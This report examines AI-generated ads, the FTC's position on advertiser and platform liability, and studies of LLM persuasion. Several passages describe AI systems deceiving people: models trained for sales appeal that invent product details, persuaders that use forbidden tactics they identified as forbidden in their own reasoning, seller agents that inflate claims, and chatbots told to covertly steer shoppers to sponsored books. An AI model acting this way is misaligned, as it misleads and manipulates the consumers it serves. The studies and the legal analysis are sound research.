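Suppose the owner of the blanket shop types "a warm throw for your sofa", the tool suggests "a pure merino wool throw", and she selects it. She is liable under Section 5, just as she was for the product page. This is reasonable, since she is the one who can check the fibre label. She would still be liable if a fully automatic system had written the ad, even though she might never have read the claim.

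Meta's liability is less clear. The duty to have evidence for objective claims also falls on advertising agencies, and a tool that writes ad copy does part of an agency's work. Meta could answer that an agency knows its client's product, while the tool only offers wording that the advertiser is free to reject. That answer is weaker if Facebook also promotes the false version. When the owner approves five texts and the one about merino wool gets the most clicks, Facebook will tend to show it to more people, though nobody at Meta or the shop chose this. The FTC has changed its position on Rytr, another AI writing tool, which has left the liability of toolmakers in general unsettled.

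On 24 September 2026, the FTC (2026) asked for public comment on whether to update its rule against impersonating government agencies and businesses to address platforms' role in promoting impersonation scams. Such impersonation was already illegal before the FTC adopted the rule in 2024, but the rule allows the agency to seek civil penalties and compensation for consumers. The FTC announced no specific changes to the rule and may instead take other action against ad-optimisation practices (*FTC Seeks Public Comment on Updating Impersonation Rule to Address Platforms' Role*, 2026).

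MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026) quotes the FTC's objection to the incentives of platforms that "profit from optimizing online ads for third parties" whether or not those third parties are legitimate. Law360's *FTC Eyes Tech Cos.' Profits In Fight Against Online Scam Ads* quotes the agency as saying that optimisation tools let tech companies "internalize the revenue but externalize the risk." AdLlama's training objective fits this description because it rewards clicks regardless of who the advertiser is. A fraudster posing as a bank would get the same help with wording as a bookstore. But the rule would not cover the blanket ad, because the shop isn't pretending to be anyone else.

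Much of the disagreement is over what a platform must know before it is liable. In March 2024, the FTC proposed extending the rule to companies that knowingly provide goods and services for impersonation, according to Justia's *Federal Trade Commission December 26, 2024* (2024). Targeted News Service reports that the Association for Competitive Technology, a trade group, wants liability to depend on knowledge and a safe harbor for platforms, while the National Consumers League wants the rule to cover all scam impersonations and hold platforms accountable. A knowledge requirement would protect a platform that runs millions of ads without looking closely at them, which is roughly what the FTC is complaining about.

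Platforms may also have a defense in Section 230, a federal law that generally protects websites from liability for content that other people provide. The think tank TechFreedom opposes the FTC's proposal in *FTC’s Platform Liability Rule Violates Section 230*, which says the FTC reads this law as protecting only passive hosting, not recommending or promoting other people's content. According to TechFreedom, all but one of the appeals court decisions contradict that reading. In the exception, *Anderson v. TikTok*, the judges treated a platform's recommendations as its own speech. TechFreedom argues that even the biggest platforms would go out of business if people could sue them for recommending content.

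AI-written ads could let the FTC avoid that dispute, because Section 230 does not protect a platform for content it creates itself. If Meta's model added the words "pure merino wool", Meta helped create the claim as well as promote it. Meta's best reply would be that the advertiser read the suggestion and adopted it as her own. That is a fair argument for AdLlama, which required an advertiser to select every version, but would be much harder to make for a system that writes and runs ads without the advertiser's approval.

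## Sales pitches that became less truthful as they sold more

Meta's test of AdLlama did not measure whether the ads were true. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) measured both sales appeal and truthfulness in a much smaller experiment at Stanford University. They trained two small LLMs to write pitches that appealed to simulated shoppers, and used another LLM to count the pitches that misrepresented the product. The average rate of misrepresentation rose in every comparison, but usually by only a few pitches per thousand.

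Moloch is a biblical god said to have demanded child sacrifice. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* (2025) traces El and Zou's use of the name to blogger Scott Alexander's essay about races to the bottom, in which each competitor acts in its own interest and all end up worse off.

### The simulated shop

The researchers gave the two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, real Amazon descriptions of 1,024 electronics products and asked for a one-paragraph pitch that would encourage customers to buy "while staying true to the provided description." Each model wrote two competing pitches for every product.

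Twenty simulated shoppers read both pitches, wrote down what they thought and chose one. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played all of them, using short character biographies. The shoppers included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. In a second version of the experiment, each shopper had a random combination of age, sex, education, income and urban or rural home.

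El and Zou trained the models in two ways. In the simpler one, they kept the pitch that most shoppers chose and trained the model to imitate it, along with the reasoning the model had written beforehand. The other, which they call text feedback, also trained the model to predict the shoppers' comments. It minimises:

−log π(*m*win | *a*) − *λ* × Σ log π(*t*i | *a*, *m*1, *m*2)

Here π is the probability that the model gives to a text, *a* is the product description, *m*1 and *m*2 are the two pitches, *m*win is the winning pitch, and *t*i is what shopper *i* wrote about them. The sum covers all 20 shoppers, and *λ*, which the researchers set to 1, controls how much the shoppers' comments count. The simpler method uses only the first term, and neither term penalises a false claim.

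### How invented details win

The shoppers saw only the two pitches, not Amazon's description, and their instructions presented the pitches as two different products. If one pitch mentioned soft silicone and the other left out the material, a shopper who liked silicone had a good reason to pick the first. The shoppers never received a product, so they couldn't find out if a pitch was false.

Measurements found false claims in 2.28% of untrained Llama's pitches. If a pitch with a false claim had a 60% chance of beating an honest one, about 2.7% of the winning pitches would be false, and a model trained to imitate the winners would learn to make false claims slightly more often. El and Zou trained for only one round, but if a model matched the winners' rate exactly in each of ten rounds, about 13% of its pitches would be false.

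The prompt included an instruction to stay truthful, but following it was not a criterion for choosing the winning pitches. A winning pitch became a training example even if it violated the instruction.

### The results

After training, the researchers had the models write pitches for 1,024 new products. Simulated shoppers compared these with the untrained models' pitches, and GPT-4o judged which ones were misrepresentations. The figures for the shoppers with biographies were as follows:

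| Model | Training | Choices won against the untrained model | Misrepresentation | Rise in percentage points | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | – | 0.91% | – | – |
| Qwen | Winners only | 50.08% | 1.43% | 0.52 | 57.1% |
| Qwen | Winners and comments | 50.52% | 1.27% | 0.36 | 39.6% |
| Llama | None | – | 2.28% | – | – |
| Llama | Winners only | 56.26% | 2.41% | 0.13 | 5.7% |
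| Llama | Winners and comments | 55.93% | 2.60% | 0.32 | 14.0% |

El and Zou's abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. In their detailed results, the two numbers appear to come from different training methods. When Llama was trained only on winning pitches, sales rose by 6.26 points and misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. When it was trained with comments, sales rose by 5.93 points and misrepresentation rose by 14.0%. The abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, still pairs the 6.3% with the 14.0%.

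The "increase in sales" is also a win rate, meaning that simulated shoppers chose the trained model's pitch about 56% of the time, when equally good pitches would each win 50%. The effect could be much smaller in a real shop, where customers can choose to buy nothing.

The 14.0% rise amounts to about three more false pitches per thousand, and even that is uncertain because the whole rise comes from one of GPT-4o's three rounds of judging. GPT-4o flagged 1.76%, 2.54% and 2.54% of untrained Llama's pitches in the three rounds, compared with 2.73%, 2.54% and 2.54% after training with comments. These figures support a complaint by a reader of Language Log's post about the "spurious precision" of the abstract's percentages.

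The measured rate for untrained Qwen was 0.91% with the first set of shoppers and 1.17% with the second, even though the shoppers' preferences can't have affected an untrained model. That difference of 0.26 points is larger than some of the effects in the table.

Training for the second set of shoppers again raised misrepresentation for both models and both methods, by between 6% and 47%. Misrepresentation therefore rose in all eight comparisons, which would be fairly surprising if training had no effect, although the comparisons are not independent because each untrained model is the baseline for two of them. Training probably made the pitches somewhat less truthful, but the experiment is too small to show by how much.

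It is also doubtful that the models that sold more lied more. Qwen's misrepresentation rose most, by 57.1%, in a case where it gained almost no wins. With the second set of shoppers, Qwen trained with comments won 57.75% of choices, but its misrepresentation rose by only 6%. El and Zou report a strong correlation between performance and misalignment in eight of ten cases across sales, elections and social media, but each case compares only an untrained model and two trained versions of it.

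False claims also can't explain most of Llama's gain. Even if the 2.60% of pitches that GPT-4o flagged had won every choice, they would have added only 1.3 points to its win rate, which rose by 5.93. If GPT-4o caught most of the false claims, a seller could delete the flagged pitches and keep nearly all of the extra wins. The false claims would then be a by-product of the training, so "bargain" would be the wrong word for them.

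### The judge of misrepresentation

How much GPT-4o missed depends partly on what the researchers asked it. They asked whether a pitch would "directly or indirectly recommend, instruct, justify, or minimize conduct" likely to count as unfair or deceptive under Section 5. A pitch containing an invented material doesn't recommend deceptive conduct, so a model applying the question literally might not flag it. For social media posts, the researchers instead asked whether the text contained numbers missing from the source. A similar question about product details would have suited the sales experiment better and might have produced a much higher count.

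To validate the judge, El and Zou labelled 20 pitches by hand. The judge's labels matched theirs on 18, and they recorded the other two as misrepresentations it had missed. This sample is too small to validate the judge on such a rare problem. Only ten of the pitches were honest, and a judge that wrongly flagged one honest pitch in a hundred would have a 90% chance of labelling all ten correctly. Errors at that rate could account for all of Qwen's 0.91% misrepresentation rate before training.

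### The test on people

El and Zou also showed paid participants 49 pairs of product descriptions, each with one from before training and one from after, and asked which would make them more likely to buy the product. The 38 participants who passed attention checks made 925 choices and preferred the trained model's description 520 times, or 56.2%, close to the 55.93% in simulation.

The reported two-sided p-value of 0.00016 is valid only if all 925 choices were independent. But about 19 people judged each pair, and a particularly good or bad description would have influenced all of them. If two people's answers about the same pair had a correlation of 0.2, the result would fall just short of conventional statistical significance.

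The test supports the claim that pitches trained on simulated shoppers can appeal to real people. It doesn't show that people fall for invented details, because at a misrepresentation rate of 2.6%, only about one of the 49 trained descriptions would have contained any.

### Longer training

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication. The researchers trained two small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. Each case had a fixed list of evidence, which made invented claims easier to identify than in a sales pitch. Another LLM played a juror and stated how strongly it believed in convicting after each of three exchanges. The training rewarded the prosecutor for raising that belief.

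With a juror who started at 10%, the prosecutors went from about one invented claim per trial to more than six after 100 training steps. They also invented more claims when they played a seller persuading a buyer to view a house, a task they had not trained on. These increases are much stronger evidence than three extra pitches per thousand, and the heavier training is a likely reason for the larger effect.

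Wei and colleagues then looked at which tactics were associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, after adjusting for the case, prompt and model. False information, misrepresentation and pressure were among the most effective, but so were some honest tactics, such as logical argument. The reward did not depend on whether a tactic was honest, so training could favour whichever tactics were easiest to learn.

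Some of the made-up claims were mistakes rather than deliberate lies. When the researchers asked the models whether a made-up claim was true, the models sometimes said it was, and they became worse at spotting such claims as training went on. After being taught to recognise made-up claims, the models did so almost perfectly, but they used about as many dishonest or coercive tactics as before.

A prompt defining acceptable and unacceptable tactics reduced the unacceptable ones by 6% in one model and 14% in the other before training, but the effect faded as training continued. In some cases the model correctly identified the forbidden tactics in its written reasoning but used them in its argument anyway. El and Zou's much shorter instruction to stay true was even less likely to remain effective during training.

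Penalising the unacceptable tactics directly worked better and cut them by more than half, though the models gained less persuasive power. Starting from honest examples written by a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, improved the results further. The penalties were less effective against false claims than against pressure, even though false claims are the more obvious legal risk for sellers.

### Competition without training

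Current models can also inflate their claims without being trained to sell. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) created markets for real software tools that collect data from Amazon and Instagram. AI agents acting as sellers wrote the tools' descriptions, and other AI agents acting as buyers chose between the tools. Each seller saw a sample of its own tool's output, its rivals' descriptions and how often buyers had chosen each tool. Its only instruction was to get its tool chosen more often.

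Sellers using each of the five models tested came to advertise data that their tools mostly failed to return. Four of the models stayed fairly close to the evidence, and their final descriptions averaged at most 0.8 claims that the sample output did not support, compared with 4.7 on Amazon for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The Gemini sellers also copied successful rivals until the descriptions were nearly alike. Buyers' success rate on Amazon in finding a tool that could answer their question then fell from 89% to about 30%, little better than choosing at random.

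Adding one sentence that told the Gemini sellers to claim only what their tools returned largely fixed the problem. An honesty instruction did much less in the simulated market in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), where LLM merchants under competitive pressure still invented attributes in 63% to 80% of cases. The difference may be due to what the sellers knew. Tang and colleagues gave their sellers a record to check against, while Yang and Fan's merchants saw only some of the product's true attributes and had gaps to fill.

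Yang and colleagues had more success with a penalty. Their platform lowered a merchant's rating when the merchant drew more complaints than an honest seller would get by chance, and a lower rating meant fewer sales. The merchants invented much less when a falling rating also triggered a reminder to reconsider what might have caused it. El and Zou's market had no such check because shoppers could not complain.

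Persuasive writing can be accurate. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes an AI system that wrote property listings from supplied facts, such as price and floor area, and chose which features to emphasise. The paper reports that the system's listings were mostly faithful to the facts and contained fewer invented or inaccurate details than those by human estate agents. A model further trained on human-written listings was also less accurate than the system, apparently because it had become less likely to copy facts from its instructions.

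### The watch case under the deception test

El and Zou give the example of three pitches for a case that fits the Garmin Fenix 5X, a sports watch. The untrained model's pitch urges customers to protect the watch and doesn't mention what the case is made of. After training on winners, the pitch includes the phrase "Made from high-quality materials". After training with comments, it mentions "soft and flexible silicone material", although Amazon's description does not mention silicone.

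The untrained model's pitch is the safest under Section 5. Leaving out the material is unlikely to be deceptive, because nothing in the pitch suggests a particular material. The word "protect" implies that the case protects the watch, so the seller needs a reasonable basis for that claim, but an ordinary case that covers the watch would probably meet the standard.

"High-quality materials" is probably puffery, because it is vague and almost every seller says it. El and Zou call it a gray area, and the surrounding words could change whether it counts as puffery. Next to a promise that the case will survive years of hard use, the phrase would help imply durability, which the seller would have to support. It could also mislead if the case were made from a cheap plastic that cracks easily. Wording like this may be a more common problem than outright invention. When Salvi and colleagues told chatbots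 to promote sponsored books, the chatbots embellished their descriptions far more often than they made up facts.

The silicone claim is express, and the FTC would presume that it matters to buyers. A runner might choose silicone because it bends and feels soft against the wrist. But El and Zou go too far in treating the claim as a clear misrepresentation, because the product may be made of silicone even though Amazon's description doesn't say so.

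If the case is hard plastic, the claim is false and the seller has broken the law. If it is silicone and the seller has the manufacturer's specification on file, the claim is lawful even though the LLM was guessing. If it is silicone but the seller never checked, the claim is unlawful for the same reason as the blanket shop's untested claim about fifty washes.

El and Zou's measure and the legal test can therefore give different results for the same pitch. A seller should confirm or delete any detail in a pitch that isn't in the source. Here, the seller would only need to check the manufacturer's specification.

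### Manipulative designs in shopping pages

LLMs also build the pages on which pitches appear. In an earlier study, 20 people used ChatGPT to create product or checkout pages, and every page contained at least one manipulative design. In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) followed this up by asking four LLMs for 1,080 parts of shopping sites, such as search panels, carts and membership forms. Interaction designers examined each part, and a design counted as deceptive if at least two of them judged it deceptive.

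They found at least one deceptive design in 55.8% of the parts. When the prompt mentioned neither business nor user interests, the figure was 52.5%. Instructions to pursue business goals, such as maximising sales, raised it by 15.8 percentage points, while instructions to serve users lowered it by only 5.8. Deceptive designs appeared in all 72 banners advertising deals and 82% of membership cancellation forms, but in only 6% of search panels.

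Nobody asked for these manipulative designs, but the prompt may have encouraged them. It asked for output that would "closely resemble a real-world e-commerce website", and real shopping sites contain many manipulative designs. It also banned placeholder text, so a model asked for a banner of current deals had to invent the deals.

The definition of deception was broad too. The most common type, 226 of about 1,060 instances, was using color to influence shoppers, such as a red button to create urgency. A red button doesn't state or imply anything false, so it would rarely be deceptive under Section 5. Another 114 instances involved hidden or missing information, including sign-up forms that collected email addresses without a privacy policy, though on a finished site the policy might appear elsewhere on the page.

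Other designs would be harder to defend. Some product lists showed high ratings without the number of reviews, so a shopper could mistake one person's opinion for a consensus. Some carts didn't let shoppers remove an item, and some cancellation forms let members pause but not cancel. The last two designs might be unfair even if every word on the page were true, because they could cost people money they did not intend to spend.

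Chen and colleagues compared the mix of tactics in the LLMs' designs with a survey of about 11,000 existing shopping sites. Social pressure and similar tactics, including low-stock warnings, made up 91% of the deceptive designs on those sites and 14% of those by LLMs. The LLMs relied more on color, layout and missing information. The comparison covers only the types of tactic, so it doesn't show whether LLMs produce more manipulative pages than human designers do.

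In a second study of 216 parts, the researchers tried several prompts meant to reduce deceptive designs. Asking the models to design around human values worked better than explicitly telling them to avoid deception.

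## Ads written to fit personality or use persuasion principles

Without training a model, a seller can try to make AI ads more persuasive by telling an ordinary LLM what kind of person to write for or which psychological technique to use. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, tested both approaches on ads for an invented phone. AI ads aimed at a personality trait did about as well as human-written ones, and people chose those built on a persuasion principle 59.1% of the time. Other researchers have found that tailoring helps little or that ads made by people work better.

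### Matching ads to personality

Psychologists often describe personality using five traits. The first Xphone study used two of them, openness (curiosity about new ideas and experiences) and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel distressed). The blanket shop might promise open readers "a new way to spend an evening" and worriers "one less thing to think about tonight". Both lines are meant to make the blanket feel relevant without stating a fact about it, though a line that reassures worriers could also imply that the blanket is durable.

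The researchers asked GPT-3.5 for a one-line ad for each trait and took two human-written lines from an earlier study. Each of 400 Americans saw one line with a picture and rated the ad and their interest in buying on a five-point scale. They then saw all four lines, picked a favorite and filled in a personality questionnaire.

The AI's lines got 51.1% of the picks and the human lines got 48.9%. With 400 people, chance could easily move that share by 5 percentage points either way, so this is a tie. The results varied by trait. The human openness line beat the AI's by 31.8% to 26.2%, while the AI's neuroticism line beat the human one by 24.9% to 17.0%. These picks came from everyone, whatever their personality, so they don't show whether matching ads to personality works.

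Meguellati and colleagues found that people high in openness rated their interest in buying a phone at 4.14 after seeing an AI-written ad line aimed at openness, compared with 3.69 for everyone else who saw it. People high in neuroticism gave lower ratings than everyone else after seeing the AI's line aimed at neuroticism (3.77 compared with 4.15), but that difference was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that matching ads to personality works for openness. However, they compared different people's ratings of the same ad, and people high in openness may be keener on any new phone because they are more curious. A better test would be whether they prefer an ad written for them to one written for somebody else.

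### Four persuasion principles

The second study used ads built on authority, consensus, scarcity or cognition (here, an appeal to reason). The lines below are invented ads for the blanket from earlier.

| Principle | What the buyer is meant to conclude | Line with a checkable fact | Line without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | An expert has already judged this for me | "Doctors recommend the Aldermoor throw." | "For people who know quality." |
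| Consensus | So many people can't all be wrong | "More than 5,000 sold this winter." | "Everyone's favorite throw." |
| Scarcity | I'll lose my chance if I keep looking | "Only three left." | "Don't miss out." |
| Cognition | The features give me good reasons to buy | "70% wool, and machine washable." | "The sensible choice." |

The shop needs evidence for every line in the third column. One friendly doctor's endorsement isn't enough to support "Doctors recommend", since many readers would assume that doctors in general hold this view and that the blanket has some health benefit. "Only three left" may stop being true when a delivery arrives later that day. The lines in the last column are mostly puffery, though "Don't miss out" beside a countdown clock implies a real deadline.

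The cognition line is the easiest to write honestly because the seller already knows what the blanket is made of. If the owner asks an LLM for an authority ad and supplies no endorsements, the model can only be vague or make up an endorsement.

### The choice between AI and human ads

For each persuasion principle, 200 Americans chose between one AI ad and one human ad, both with text and a picture. For the AI ads, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 wrote candidate texts, the image generator Midjourney made the pictures, and a researcher with no advertising training picked the version to use. Participants chose the AI ad 63.0% of the time for authority, 62.5% for consensus, 59.5% for cognition and 51.5% for scarcity, though the lead for scarcity was not statistically significant.

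The study can't show how much the LLM's words contributed, because participants also responded to the ads' visuals. When they explained their choices, about a third of the comments praised the AI ads' colors or how well the picture suited the text. One person who preferred the AI's authority ad said its dark colors suggested a professor's lecture room.

The study also used only four pairs of ads. With 800 people, the preference for these AI ads is very unlikely to be due to chance, but a different four pairs could have given a different result. Treating the pairs as a sample of possible ads gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 51% to 68% for that preference. Meguellati and colleagues describe the AI's competitors as human experts but don't say who made the human ads, so it is hard to know how good the AI had to be to win.

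The study also doesn't show which principle sells best. Both ads in a pair used the same principle, so the 63.0% for authority means that the AI's authority ad beat the human one, not that authority is a good way to sell phones. The researchers suggest that the AI had no advantage with scarcity because shoppers distrust urgent messages. They may be right, but it is just as possible that the two scarcity ads were equally good.

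Participants who liked the authority and consensus ads mentioned "credentials" and the variety of people shown. The Xphone doesn't exist, so it has no expert backers or satisfied owners. A real seller who wanted the same effect would have to find experts who back the product and owners who are satisfied with it.

### When people suspected AI

After choosing an ad, participants guessed which one was AI-made, and 58.4% guessed correctly. Of those who guessed correctly, 50.3% had chosen the AI ad, compared with 71.5% of those who guessed wrong. Meguellati and colleagues call this 21.2-point gap a "detection penalty" and stress that 50.3% is still above the human ads' overall share of 40.9%. But the 50.3% should be compared with the 49.7% of correct guessers who chose the human ad, which shows that the AI's lead disappeared in this group.

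Calling this a "penalty" also implies that suspicion caused the lower preference. The researchers asked about AI only after people had chosen an ad, and did not randomly select people to be told which ads were AI-written, so choosing an ad may have made people reluctant to call it machine-made. The results for each principle also fit poorly with a strong penalty, since people spotted the AI's consensus ad most often (75.5% of the time), yet it was one of the two most popular. Experiments that randomly add an AI label are better evidence, and NYU Stern reports one in which telling people about the AI cut an ad's click-through rate by 31.5%.

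### Tailored ads on Meta's platforms

In the Xphone studies, people said what they preferred. For *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, a paper for the 2026 social media conference ICWSM, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues instead paid to run AI ads on Meta's platforms in the UK and counted likes, comments, shares and saves. They tailored the ads, which promoted a Guardian travel article, to women, men, people aged 18 to 24 or people over 55.

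They tailored the text in three ways: adapting its language to the group, adding themes the group might like, or emphasising suitable details already in the article. GPT-4o rated a larger set of these ads for faithfulness to the source. Ads that emphasised existing details scored highest, at 3.77 out of 5, and those with added themes scored lowest, at 3.26. Sellers can therefore personalise ads more safely by choosing among true facts for each audience than by asking the model for new ones.

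Tailoring did not consistently increase engagement. Among people over 55, 14% of those reached responded to adapted language, compared with 19% for an untailored text and 13% for the picture alone. In the raw figures, adapted language did better than untailored text among women (27% against 21%) and young adults (26% against 20%), but with a dozen such comparisons, a few are likely to favor tailoring by chance. In both groups, the picture with no text did nearly as well as the best ad, so the wording may not have mattered much.

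The researchers also showed the texts to 800 people in a survey. Men, women and young adults most often said they would engage with the untailored version, but on Meta's platforms that version had the lowest engagement of the five among women and young adults. Older people thought others their age would like the adapted language best, but that version did badly with them. Stated preferences predicted behaviour poorly, though the survey participants were not the people who saw the ads online.

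Meta's system also decides who sees each ad, and its testing tool doesn't fully randomise this. El Fraihi and colleagues separately tested how the system delivers tailored text when the advertiser sets no target audience. Men made up 62.7% of the people reached by a picture alone, but 54.4% when the text used language adapted for women. Language adapted for people over 55 cut their share from 14% to 8%, the opposite of the intended effect. This could matter under the FTC's test for ads aimed at particular groups, because a shop that asks an LLM for a blanket ad "for anxious people" might reach more of them without selecting them as an audience.

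Tailoring worked better in a study of 21,000 consumers, in which personalised AI videos got higher click-through rates than generic videos or still images (Zaino, *AI-Generated Video Ads Are Getting Personal. Are Consumers Buying It?*). *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes mixed research on personalisation. One study reported that it made AI messages significantly more persuasive, while another found only small effects.

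### Video ads for major brands

*Research*, a Harvard Business Review article by Adam Peruta (2026), reports that AI ads did worse than human ones even when customers could not tell them apart. Peruta, who teaches at Syracuse University, worked on the study with the market research firm Ipsos. They took ten 30-second ads for brands such as Cheerios, Fiat and Visa, all made before 2021. They used Google's Gemini to infer instructions that could have produced each ad and to plan a new one, then used OpenAI's Sora 2 to turn the plan into video. People rejected faulty attempts but did not edit the results.

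Ipsos showed the 20 ads to 3,000 Americans. According to its report *AI Ads Are Good Enough* (2026), the human ads scored 14% higher on an index that predicts short-term sales and 17% higher on one for long-term brand strength. Of the people who saw an AI ad, 25% were at least somewhat confident that AI had made it. Syracuse University's *Newhouse Research Finds AI Ads Fall Short on Sales Impact* (2026) gives 13%, the same share as for the human ads. By either figure, most viewers did not spot the AI ads, so open dislike of AI is unlikely to explain much of the gap in scores.

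The indexes are forecasts based on viewers' reactions. Ipsos has checked them against estimates of real sales for other ads, which makes them more useful than a simple preference, but nobody in this study bought anything. The original ads may also have had an advantage if some viewers remembered them.

### Why the results differ

The Meta experiment and the second Xphone study addressed different questions. LLMs wrote all of El Fraihi and colleagues' texts, so they tested whether tailoring helps, not whether AI writes better ads than people. Their sample was also too small to detect modest effects. Each version reached roughly 500 to 800 people, and with 600 per version, a difference under about 5 percentage points would be hard to distinguish from chance. A gain as large as AdLlama's 6.7% would have added only about 1.5 percentage points.

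Peruta's result conflicts more directly with the 59.1%, since both studies compared AI ads with human ones. One likely reason for the conflict is that Sora 2's ads were compared with ads that major brands had paid to make and thought worth running, while the makers of the human Xphone ads are unknown.

The medium probably matters too. A still ad needs one good picture and a slogan, but a 30-second video often has to tell a story or be funny. In Ipsos' results, the strongest AI ads were direct and focused on the product, while the AI's attempt at a rebellious, humorous Fiat ad was among the least emotionally stirring. Ten pairs of ads are too few to be conclusive, but evidence from still ads also supports this idea. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) describes an AI image system whose ads got more clicks than those by human designers.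 Researchers from the Technical University of Munich, Columbia and Harvard analysed more than 16 billion views of display ads and found that AI versions could match or beat human ones, especially when they didn't look AI-made. In slides published by ARF, an advertising research body, the AI images performed about as well as human ones in tighter comparisons.

The Xphone study is probably the better guide for a small shop, because the shop is more likely to be choosing between a still-image ad made by AI and one made by its owner than between Sora 2 and a television agency.

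### Pooled estimates

A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants that compared LLMs with human persuaders. They used Hedges' *g*, which puts results from different scales into a common unit:

*g* = (*M*LLM − *M*human) / *s*

The *M* terms are the average outcomes for people persuaded by an LLM and by a human, and *s* is the typical spread of individual scores. The formula omits a small correction for sample size. The pooled result was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If the typical spread is 25 points on a 100-point scale, a result of 0.02 is a difference of half a point. Huang and Wang's earlier *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* combined 121 experiments on many kinds of AI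 and also found no overall difference.

A newer estimate shows a small advantage for LLMs. Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSynthesis*, built a system of AI agents that finds studies, extracts their numbers and pools them without human help. From eight studies, it calculated a *g* of 0.143, or about 3.6 points on the same scale, with an interval for *g* from 0.06 to 0.23. The researchers consider this close to the earlier 0.02, although that estimate showed no clear difference.

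The older figure is more trustworthy on whether LLMs persuade better than people do. The automated system's question also allowed comparisons with messages that humans didn't write, and one of its eight studies measured whether people liked LLM messages, not whether the messages persuaded them. But Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching in May 2025, and the newest model they covered was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so their result describes models that are now well out of date.

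The results behind both averages also varied widely from study to study. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that 76% of the variation in their results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, and the automated system's figure was 88%. A seller therefore can't assume that either average applies to a particular ad.

### From politics and health to buying

Hölbling and colleagues' seven studies covered politics, vaccination and other health topics, propaganda and a quiz, but none involved buying anything. In some, the human competition was also weak. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, one of the seven, found an LLM's messages about as persuasive as those written by ordinary people, but notes that professionals might have done better than the LLM. That result is weak evidence of how an LLM would compare with a professional copywriter.

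Recent models beat skilled persuaders in conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared several models with elite debaters, who had researched the issues and could earn bonuses. The debaters moved people's views on UK policies by 8.3 percentage points compared with a neutral chat, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. But when the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of human messages, it only matched debaters who had received extra coaching. Its advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. A shopping chatbot can do that and adapt to the customer's replies, but a one-line ad gives an LLM no more room for information than it gives a human writer.

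Results about attitudes may not carry over to behavior, even within politics. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the conversations that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that got the most people to sign it. People who felt they had learned more changed their attitudes more, but were not noticeably more likely to sign. Similarly, a product description could teach shoppers a lot about a blanket without increasing sales.

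Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI conversation was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children. This is the closest result to a purchase in this research, but donors don't have to compare prices or decide whether they need a product. The comparison with fundraisers is also limited because they had to work by text.

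The results from Wine Access and from the retail platform studied by Fang and colleagues are better evidence about sales copy than any of the pooled figures, because those results measure purchases.

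## A shopping chatbot that steers buyers to sponsored books

Unlike an ad, which praises its own product, a shopping chatbot also describes the competitors, so whoever writes its instructions can influence what a buyer thinks of the alternatives. Such steering makes a chatbot's answers serve an aim other than the one the user expects. Salvi and colleagues measured it in two preregistered experiments, recording their predictions and methods before collecting data. Chatbots instructed to promote certain books got most people to pick one of them, and most people reported no bias.

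### The bookshop

The researchers recruited 2,012 people in the US who read e-books on at least one or two days a week. Each chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles, taken from readers' lists of the best books of the 2010s and 2020s. Prices ran from $2.99 to $10 and averaged $7.40, but participants expected to get their book free.

Software randomly chose a fifth of the books shown to each person and marked them as sponsored, though no publisher had paid. Because the choice was random, the sponsored books were on average no better than the others and no closer to what the person wanted. People who ignored the promotion would therefore pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

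There were five groups of about 400 people:

- **Search with placement.** People used an ordinary search page that put unlabelled sponsored books at the top.
- **Chat with placement.** A chatbot showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first, and used the catalogue's own descriptions.
- **Plain persuasion.** The chatbot wrote the descriptions itself. Its instructions were to "strongly nudge the user to select sponsored products" and never to reveal this.
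- **Labelled persuasion.** The chatbot tried just as hard, but the researchers warned people that it would promote some products, and a "Sponsored" label appeared beside each one.
- **Subtle persuasion.** The chatbot had to persuade people without raising suspicion, partly by keeping its descriptions similar in length.

Each person in a chat group used one of five leading models of the time: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and two Chinese models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b. Those who used the first three models took part in January 2026, and those who used the Chinese models took part in February.

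### How many people chose a sponsored book

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | 95% confidence interval | Per 1,000 shoppers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search with placement | 22.4% | 18.3% to 26.5% | 224 |
| Chat with placement | 26.8% | 22.5% to 31.2% | 268 |
| Plain persuasion | 61.2% | 56.4% to 65.9% | 612 |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 50.6% to 60.4% | 555 |
| Subtle persuasion | 40.7% | 35.9% to 45.5% | 407 |

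Out of every thousand shoppers, 388 more chose a sponsored book with plain persuasion than with search. The plausible range is about 301 to 475, after adjusting for the number of comparisons the researchers made. Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference by itself. The two placement groups differed by 44 shoppers per thousand, which could be due to chance.

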